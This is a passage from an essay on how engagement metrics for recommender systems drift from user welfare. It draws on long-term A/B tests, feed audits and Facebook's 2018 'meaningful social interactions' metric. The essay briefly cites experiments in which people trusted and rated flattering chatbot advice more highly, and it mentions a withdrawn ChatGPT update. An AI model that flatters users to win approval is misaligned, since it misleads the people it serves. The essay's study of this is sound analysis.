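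These experiments come closer to measuring trust than most usage data. People have to decide whether to click on an ad before seeing the page behind it, so they rely partly on what they expect to find. When two groups see the same ads and one clicks less, the difference reflects expectations or habits that people formed earlier. But someone can learn to ignore the ads and still trust the search results. Google's team also measured groups, not individuals, so part of the difference could arise because people who dislike ads left one group sooner. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this kind of bias explains their results, because ad quality would be unlikely to predict it, but poor ads might well affect who leaves.

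Because each experiment took months, the team built a model that predicts the learned effect from measures of ad quality available in a short test. The long experiments yielded very few data points, so the team kept the model simple. It works for a fairly large class of changes to which ads appear and how many, but the effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. The team then built these predictions into the metric it uses to judge short experiments.

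As a result, in 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team reports was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported the view that "more ads equals more money".

A long-running experiment corrects a metric only if users can eventually tell good from bad. People who click on a misleading ad soon find out that it misled them. But participants who received flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted it more, so a long-running experiment could have favoured flattery.

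### Changes whose effects reversed

Several companies have found that a change which looked bad in the first weeks turned out well, or the opposite.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Usage falls | Usage is higher after a year |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is up after three months |
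| Facebook removes quality terms from some users' ranking | Impressions are up about 0.4% after one month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube shifts from clicks to watch time (2012) | Views drop by 20% | Retention rises in the long run |
| Bing deliberately shows less relevant search results | People work harder to refine their searches | People return less often |

Facebook's data scientists described the notification test in *Notifications: Why Less Is More*, a 2022 post on the company's Analytics at Meta blog. They sent a group of users only the few notifications most relevant to each person, such as those likely to get the top rating in a user survey. People visited less at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they let the test run for a year. The loss gradually shrank and then became a gain, which they attributed to people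 opening Facebook more on their own initiative when they were interrupted less. The post also reports higher user satisfaction.

Meta has continued to reduce notifications. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a system that penalises repetitive notifications, such as several about the same author. Instagram now sends significantly fewer each day, and people click on a larger share of them. That share would rise even if people's attitudes stayed the same. If people click on two of ten notifications and the company drops five of the eight they ignored, the rate doubles from 20% to 40% without any more clicks. The higher rate is therefore weaker evidence than a year-long comparison of total usage.

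YouTube's result comes from Cristos Goodrow, quoted in a 2018 book by the investor John Doerr. The company lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and after three weeks watch time was down 0.5%. Watch time was YouTube's main measure of success at that stage, so this loss would normally count against a launch. By three months, people with the new ranking were watching more than a holdout group without it. Even a month-long test might have led YouTube to keep promoting these videos.

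Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing quality terms. The 0.4% gain comes from a 2019 internal document, and Cunningham and colleagues take the later decline from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Two years gives users time to adjust, but the product can also change in that time. If Facebook added new quality terms to the normal feed during that period, part of the decline would reflect those additions rather than a slow reaction to the original change.

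YouTube's move to watch time in 2012 provides the weakest causal evidence of these cases. The company changed the whole service, and its public account compares results before and after the change rather than between randomly assigned groups. Online video was growing quickly in those years, so some of the rise in retention might have happened anyway. The new formula also still included clicks, so the result does not show that clicks were useless.

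Microsoft's test on its search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results, which makes it easier to interpret. These users put more effort into rewording their queries to complete the same task. A team that counted queries could have mistaken this for growing interest. According to the researchers, whom Sigerson and colleagues quote, users "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". The researchers measured the drop in visits and inferred the loss of confidence to explain it.

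### How often a longer test changes the answer

These cases are probably unusual. Most of the experts at the workshop did not consider reversals a common problem, and they thought published work exaggerates their frequency because a reversal makes a more interesting story. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, a test of badges first raised the number of daily users by 7%, and this gain later shrank to 2.5% but did not reverse. The experts named three areas where reversals are more likely: content quality or relevance, games that push players to spend, and some pricing tests. Most of the cases in the table belong to the first area, which is also where a recommender's metric is most likely to stop serving the recommender's purpose.

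The most systematic check is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 versions. It compared conclusions from the first 14 days with those from the full 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, though other percentages in the paper imply a slightly lower figure. The 14-day results would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly harmful over 63 days.

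The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right for the roughly 79% of versions that had no significant effect over 63 days. The short-term results identified 65% of the versions that qualified for launch on the 63-day results. Shorter tests are still worthwhile for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests would allow up to four times as many.

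Netflix's longer measure was also an average over all 63 days, including the first 14. In the clickbait example above, total views would be about 0.5% below normal on day 63, but the average change since the start would still be roughly zero. Netflix's result is good evidence that two weeks can stand in for two months on its own service, but a 63-day comparison could not have detected reversals like those at Facebook, which took one and two years.

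A short test that gets the direction of an effect right can still lead to a bad decision if it gets the size wrong. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment that the music service Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora split them among nine levels of advertising for 21 months, with more than twice as many ads at the highest level as at the lowest. People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were more likely to stop listening altogether. Over the whole period, listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long test would have suggested.

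Suppose Pandora had been willing to lose 2% of its listening in return for more advertising revenue. A month-long test showing a 1% loss would have favoured the extra ads, even though the loss would eventually have reached 3%. Running the test for a few more months might still not have shown the full loss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, the effect of ads on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

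In the first experiment, more ads led more people to pay for Pandora's ad-free version. A team that measured success by subscriptions could therefore have counted a worse free service as an improvement. Goli and colleagues do not discuss what Pandora should have done, because their agreement with Pandora let them publish the scientific results but not the policy implications for the company.

LinkedIn found much less gradual learning. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three to nine (the normal setting was six). About a million members saw each fixed setting for around three months. Like Google, the researchers compared these members with others who saw the same setting only occasionally, to separate the learned reaction from the immediate one. The learned effect on ad clicks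 and revenue was much smaller than the immediate effect. With more ads in the feed, members gradually became less likely to click on them, which reduced the revenue gain but did not cancel it. Total interactions with ordinary posts fell at once, with no further measurable change.

Yan and colleagues kept ad quality constant, and Google's team had identified quality as the main cause of learning, so the two results are compatible. LinkedIn's members adapted only a little to a larger number of similar ads, and the study did not test how they would react to worse ones. Most of the learned effects were still growing when the researchers wrote up their results.

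LinkedIn's less active members reacted most slowly. They are probably why the number of people who interacted with the feed at all kept falling where there were more ads. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests include too many very active users, because they don't count anyone who doesn't visit during the test. Short tests can therefore miss the people who react most slowly, both because the test ends too early and because many of them never enter it.

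Evidence from Facebook also counts against the idea that ads slowly wear down users' goodwill. Since 2013, the company has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) used this already existing holdout group in a 2022 survey of more than 53,000 people, with and without ads, to measure how much Facebook was worth to them. The two groups did not differ significantly, even though some members of the holdout group had gone up to nine years without ads. The study is unusual in measuring value as well as use. But it could reach only people who were still on Facebook, so it would have missed anyone the ads had driven away.

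### Engagement ranking against chronological feeds

Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. These users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back than users with engagement ranking, and the difference did not fade. If engagement ranking gradually exhausted people's patience, the users without it should eventually have become more loyal.

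Twitter began its test in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that the chronological group had about 38% fewer daily impressions (posts appearing on their screens). In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. A 2020 academic study on Facebook and Instagram also found that people spent less time with chronological feeds. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) puts the typical long-term advantage of engagement ranking at 1–9% more daily users and 10–99% more time spent. Cunningham has worked as a researcher at platforms, but most of the experiments behind these ranges are not public.

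These results are strong evidence against the simple account that engagement ranking drives users away. Several years is long enough for most habits to adjust, and people who return to a service every day presumably get something from it.

These tests, however, show only that a complete modern ranking system keeps more users than simply sorting by date. The normal feed includes hundreds of terms besides predicted engagement, many of them for quality, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters too. The tests therefore don't show how a feed based only on engagement would compare with one that also considers quality. Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms comes closer to that question, and there the feed with more quality terms kept people more active in the long run. Both results can be true if predicted engagement is a useful signal that works better combined with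 others.

More use can also expose people to more of what they would rather avoid. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that "marginally abusive" posts made up a slightly smaller share of ranked timelines than of chronological ones, but people with ranked timelines saw more of them in total because they saw many more posts. Cunningham and colleagues put the share about 8% higher in the chronological group. That group would still have seen about a third fewer such posts overall, because it had 38% fewer impressions.

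Long-term retention tests will not correct every failure of an engagement metric. According to Cunningham, platforms often retain more users when they demote clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, but fewer when they demote hate speech, abuse or extreme partisan posts. A company that relied on long-term retention alone would therefore demote clickbait but not abuse. Platforms limit abusive content for other reasons, including a sense of moral duty and pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press. If the target value includes how users treat one another, retention is also a proxy that can fail.

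### Effects outside the comparison

Most companies assign individual users to groups, so an effect that spreads beyond one group is hard to measure. The chronological feed tests, for example, recorded what happened to viewers but not to the people who wrote the posts. Cunningham believes accounting for networks of friends would increase the measured advantage of engagement ranking. If someone in the chronological group visits less and posts less, their friends in the other group also have less to read, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

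The omission may have the opposite effect for creators. Cunningham argues that Facebook alienated people who made good public posts, partly by letting copied content spread, and that many of them went to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok instead. Everyone on Facebook lost those posts, whichever test group they were in. This is one researcher's judgement, and an ordinary A/B test could neither confirm nor refute it. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar limit in their field, since an experiment on users does not measure how advertisers and publishers respond.

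The recommender itself can also respond to a test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a video platform's campaign to get people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a higher ranking to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. The campaign raised night-time use by nearly 15%. The researchers attribute this to the recommender having previously shown some of these users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. Their reactions to the reminders gave it new data, and it kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. A team that tested only whether people obeyed the reminders would have missed this change in the rest of the feed.

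Companies also limit what they can learn by choosing which tests to continue. Sigerson and colleagues say that teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if it has a very large effect, good or bad, and save long holdouts for their most important changes. Companies therefore have little long-term data on changes that looked clearly harmful at first, and would rarely discover that one of them was beneficial. YouTube could easily have ended its test of demoting tabloid videos after three weeks for this reason.

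Selection also affects which results become public. Companies have reason to publicise tests in which treating users well also benefited the business, as Google did with its ads and Facebook with its notifications. People who leak documents are more likely to choose those that show a company ignoring a problem. Both tendencies make reversals look more common than they are. Sigerson and colleagues therefore call for a systematic catalogue of how effects develop over time, covering ordinary changes as well as major ones.

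## Audits and field experiments by outside researchers

Outside research is a useful check on what companies choose to publish. Researchers without access to a platform's systems can recruit volunteers, record what the platform shows them and ask what they think of it. Many use a browser extension, a small program that can record or rearrange a web page before the user sees it. Others pay volunteers to change a setting. In a set of experiments in 2020, academics worked with Meta, which changed people's feeds for the research.

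### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter selected for its users with what those users wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. An extension hid each person's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

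Participants then rated every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to a political group and how it affected their feelings about each side. The chronological set controls for whom people choose to follow, since someone who follows angry commentators will find angry tweets in both sets.

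Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet would be angrier than 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 SD. The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). After reading the tweets, they felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and a little better about their own side (0.08 SD).

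Users rated the engagement timeline 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological timeline, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The overall gain must have come from non-political tweets, either because users preferred the ones the ranking selected or because it selected more of them. A team that tracked only the average rating would have seen a small improvement and missed the lower ratings for political tweets. Twitter's own tests had already shown that people spent more time on the service with engagement ranking.

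Some features of the audit limit how far these figures apply. Participants had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. They were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats. Participants' politics may have influenced their judgements of the tweets, so the researchers had GPT-4 make the same judgements, and the results were in the same direction.

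Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that followed people's stated preferences. Each of a person's roughly 20 tweets scored 1 if they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in Twitter's timeline. They were also less partisan and hostile, but mainly because the new timeline dropped tweets from the opposing political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common as in Twitter's timeline. Milli and colleagues therefore warn that ranking by stated preference could reinforce existing views.

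A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had first broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. However, the simulation used a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. A platform could search a much larger pool.

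### Turning the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

An audit records what a feed contains at one moment, but to find out how a feed affects people over months, researchers have to change it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did this with Meta's help around the 2020 US election. The researchers studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some users saw posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

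People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms, as users had in companies' own holdout experiments. They moved some of that time elsewhere, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months.

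One Facebook experiment removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and those without reshares spent 64% more, which implies that removing reshares cut time spent by about 5%. Polarisation did not change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment that reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This also had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

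These findings are good evidence that changing a feed for a few months does not quickly change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about value drift, because a feed can serve a user badly without making them more partisan. A deactivation experiment comes closer to measuring what people gain from a platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*). The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

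On a bell curve, a gain of 0.06 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. So people were using services that, on average, made them feel very slightly worse. But they might want other things from Facebook besides feeling better, and someone who uses it to organise a football team could reasonably accept feeling slightly worse. Deactivation also removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking, so the result cannot show which of them was responsible.

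Meta's involvement made the experiments possible but raised doubts about their independence. Michael Wagner, a professor the project asked to evaluate the collaboration, concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

Turning an algorithm off may have little effect because its earlier influence persists. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter of these had used the chronological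 feed before the experiment.

Among that quarter, people who switched to the algorithm used X more actively than those who did not (by 0.14 SD). Their opinions on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Polarisation and well-being did not change significantly. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on opinions, and the fall in engagement was not statistically significant.

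The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative content, more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what it had introduced them to.

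Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened in Meta's experiments. The Twitter audit could also understate the effect of the ranking, since part of each chronological timeline came from accounts that users had discovered through the algorithm. A company that moves long-standing users to a chronological feed would have the same problem.

The two groups may differ in other ways, because people who reject the default setting could also react differently to new content. The shift in opinion occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The results describe X as it was in 2023. The finding most relevant to value drift is that the algorithm increased use without a detectable change in life satisfaction. Seven weeks on a different feed is a small part of anyone's life, so a satisfaction question could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

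### Changing the ranking from outside

A browser extension can change one kind of content in a feed and leave the rest alone, whereas switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used such an extension on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that combined several signs of hostility to democracy or the other party, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. In total, 1,256 people completed the study, which included a week with the altered feed.

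Warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 2.1 degrees among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 degrees among people who saw more. In answers to questions placed in the feed, anger fell by about five points in the first group and rose by about five in the second, though these changes did not last until the final survey. Engagement did not differ significantly, but people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. A difference that large would matter to a company, but the study was too small to tell whether it was real.

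*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election, and 2,729 participants kept the platforms' usual rankings as a control group.

The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations and the others in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

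| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Move constructive posts up and hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Insert posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Insert political posts likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
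| Add posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Well-being did not change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

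Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures may not describe all five rankings, because they nearly match the supplement's figures for the first two combined. A simple average across the five rankings gives changes in the same directions but a much smaller increase on X (−0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X).

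Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small and sometimes positive, but a company might not consider the loss on Facebook small. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on its desktop site, so a loss of 0.29 minutes is roughly 5%. YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos was at risk over a loss a tenth of that size. On X, however, the second ranking both reduced polarisation and kept people on the site longer, so X's usual ranking was apparently not the best available even for increasing use.

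The user experience column shows an index of four questions about the previous two weeks, such as whether people had learned something useful or had an experience that affected them negatively. Across all the rankings, the index worsened by 0.038 SD, which Stray and colleagues describe as an increase in reports of negative experiences. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Bad news can be upsetting, and posts that contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant. The stereotype ranking also removed political posts that people might have valued. Adding news reduced polarisation, but users reported a worse experience.

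### Are stated preferences closer to the target value?

This conflict is part of a wider dispute about how to judge a feed. One side thinks people's stated preferences are closer to the target value than their behaviour is. The other side trusts behaviour more, or sees survey answers as just another proxy.

People who favour stated preferences point out that users click in reaction to what they see but have a moment to think when they rate it. If people click partly on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, their clicks will overstate how much they value what they click on. The Twitter audit supports this view for political tweets, since a ranking built to predict engagement chose ones that users wanted less than the newest ones. Milli and colleagues also cite a survey in which US adults believed that social media amplifies negative and hostile content but should not.

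However, behaviour may be better evidence of what people want than their survey answers, because watching something takes time and answering a question takes little effort. Someone who asks for more science documentaries and skips them every evening may lack self-control, but may also have described the person they would like to be. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*, an article on the Meta experiments, argues that users like the content in chronological feeds less and therefore spend less time on the platform. Platforms also have behavioural data for every user and almost every post, whereas few people answer surveys. Even in the Twitter audit, ratings and engagement agreed when the researchers counted all tweets.

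One weakness of the argument from time spent is that people may use a feed less either because they like it less or because it is less habit-forming. The chronological feeds in Meta's experiments contained more untrustworthy material and less incivility, so either explanation is possible. Telling the two apart would require asking people whether they were glad of the time they spent.

Stated preferences also have problems, and more careful reflection would not remove all of them. In the simulated timeline, people kept the attacks on their opponents. In earlier research on Facebook, Agan and others found that engagement ranking showed people more from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did, which suggested that people favour their own group mostly on impulse. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern for political groups, and suggest that political loyalty may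 be partly deliberate. If so, a feed that gives people what they sincerely ask for could still make a country's politics worse.

Users also cannot report effects they do not notice. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, although the altered feeds had changed how they felt about other people. In the experiments on flattering chatbots, people gave better ratings to advice that served them worse. Goodhart's law would also apply to user ratings if a platform started to rank by them.

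How close a stated preference is to the target value therefore depends on the target. If the target is whether a user wants more posts like this, a considered answer is probably better evidence than a click, but it is much weaker evidence about the user's health or about how political opponents treat each other. A company could use both measures and look for disagreement. If a category of posts gets many clicks but poor ratings, as political tweets did, the company should investigate before the ranking promotes more of them.

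No experiment described here settles the dispute. Milli and colleagues only simulated a feed based on ratings, and they say the idea that such feeds improve people's lives is largely untested. Stray and colleagues' experiment ranked posts using scores from software, not users' own ratings. A better test would rank a live feed by its users' ratings for a year and compare it with a feed ranked by engagement, using outcomes that neither ranking used, such as regret or the decision to leave.

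### What browser extensions miss

Most social media use takes place on phones, where these extensions do not work. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. These people could still see the usual ranking for up to 70% of their use, which would weaken any effect. The figures for active time have the same limitation, because someone who spent half a minute less on Facebook's website may have spent that time in the phone app, and the extension would have recorded only the decrease on the website.

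Few people agree to install such software, and fewer keep it. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit their sample, and only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably sound. But those who stayed may differ from ordinary users, for example in how much they trust researchers with their data.

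An extension can also rearrange the few dozen posts that the platform has just sent, but it cannot search everything the platform could have shown, so Piccardi and colleagues had to take their additional hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues left videos and photos without captions where they were because their software could judge only text.

The largest omission in these experiments, as in companies' tests on individual users, is how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation further, since politicians, journalists and other creators would have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the software rewards. The researchers had to drop one measure, meant to detect nuance, because it mostly tracked the length of comments. On a real platform,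 creators who discovered this could have had their work promoted by writing more.

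## Case reports from Facebook and ChatGPT

Experiments on individual users cannot show how creators would respond to a new ranking. Facebook saw how they responded when it changed its formula for everyone in 2018, and leaked documents record what its staff measured and argued about afterwards. OpenAI published an account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. Both companies said they were trying to serve their users better, and both had test results that favoured the change.

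### What Facebook wanted and what it counted

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's product teams a new goal. Until then they had tried to show people relevant content, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. The change was meant to improve users' well-being, since research suggested that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with others they cared about. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, told publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that inspired "back-and-forth discussion in the comments".

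The company had a commercial reason too. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people were writing fewer original posts. Staff never worked out why, and feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives were compatible, at least in principle, because, as an employee said in a training video, "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

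Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points to each interaction a post produced, and News Feed ranked posts to maximise total points. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents, gives these point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
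| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event replies. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or word fragments. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

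Suppose interactions between friends count in full. A holiday photo with 40 likes and two significant comments from friends scores 40 + 2 × 30 = 100. A news article on which strangers exchange twelve significant comments scores 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108. Insults earned as many points as congratulations, so an argument between strangers could outscore the photo.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would write.

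Most of this evidence concerned people giving and receiving feedback, and it did not establish whether a post with thirty comments was worth reading. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note on the surveys did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

The metric was therefore two steps away from its purpose. The first step was from well-being to interactions that people would call meaningful, and the second was from those to interactions that software could count. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Facebook helps to fund, notes that the first step rested on earlier research about active and passive use of social media. It also criticises Facebook for publishing no evaluation of whether the plan worked, though the leaked documents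 provide part of one.

### What Facebook's tests found

A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests of the new scale on some of its users before launch, at various strengths. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. Metz cites a November 2019 note reporting that people spent more time looking at News Feed. Both reports may be right, because people could have spent more time on the feed and less on the rest of Facebook.

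The effects on how users felt were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, in which the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, for example from 200 to 201 in every 1,000. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. The differences were barely significant or not significant for satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed the people who mattered to the user.

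The null result for well-being is fairly informative. If respondents were split evenly between the two groups, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the improvement that Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found when people gave up Facebook before the 2020 election. A smaller holdout group would have made the comparison less precise. Even so, the change probably had little effect on the average user's well-being within six months, although Zuckerberg had given well-being as the reason for it.

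Facebook's data scientists ran other surveys repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Quality could have declined even if the holdout comparison showed a small gain. Suppose people rate their feeds 6 out of 10 on average, and the new formula adds 0.1 for those who have it. Publishers then respond with angrier posts, which lower everyone's rating by 0.5. People with the new formula now give 5.6 and the holdout group gives 5.5, so the experiment records an improvement even though both groups are worse off than before.

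The metric also did not always serve Facebook's commercial aim. By April 2018, staff had found that it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits).

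### How publishers and political parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official. One of the site's lists, about 21 remarks it attributed to nearly all white people, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles on animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

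BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, as its traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This is a correlation, and people may click on controversial articles however Facebook ranks them. The researcher worried that publishers would exploit the pattern, and wrote in a memo that Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food" but that this "only works for so long".

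In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The parties were admitting to their own conduct, which makes these accounts more credible than complaints about a rival's, although politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their attacks.

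Figures from outside the company are harder to interpret. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about public affairs rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, which found that shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible but found it hard to know. Fourteen months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found angry reactions dominating many pages, though Nieman Lab noted that such content might have risen even without the algorithm.

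### The angry reaction

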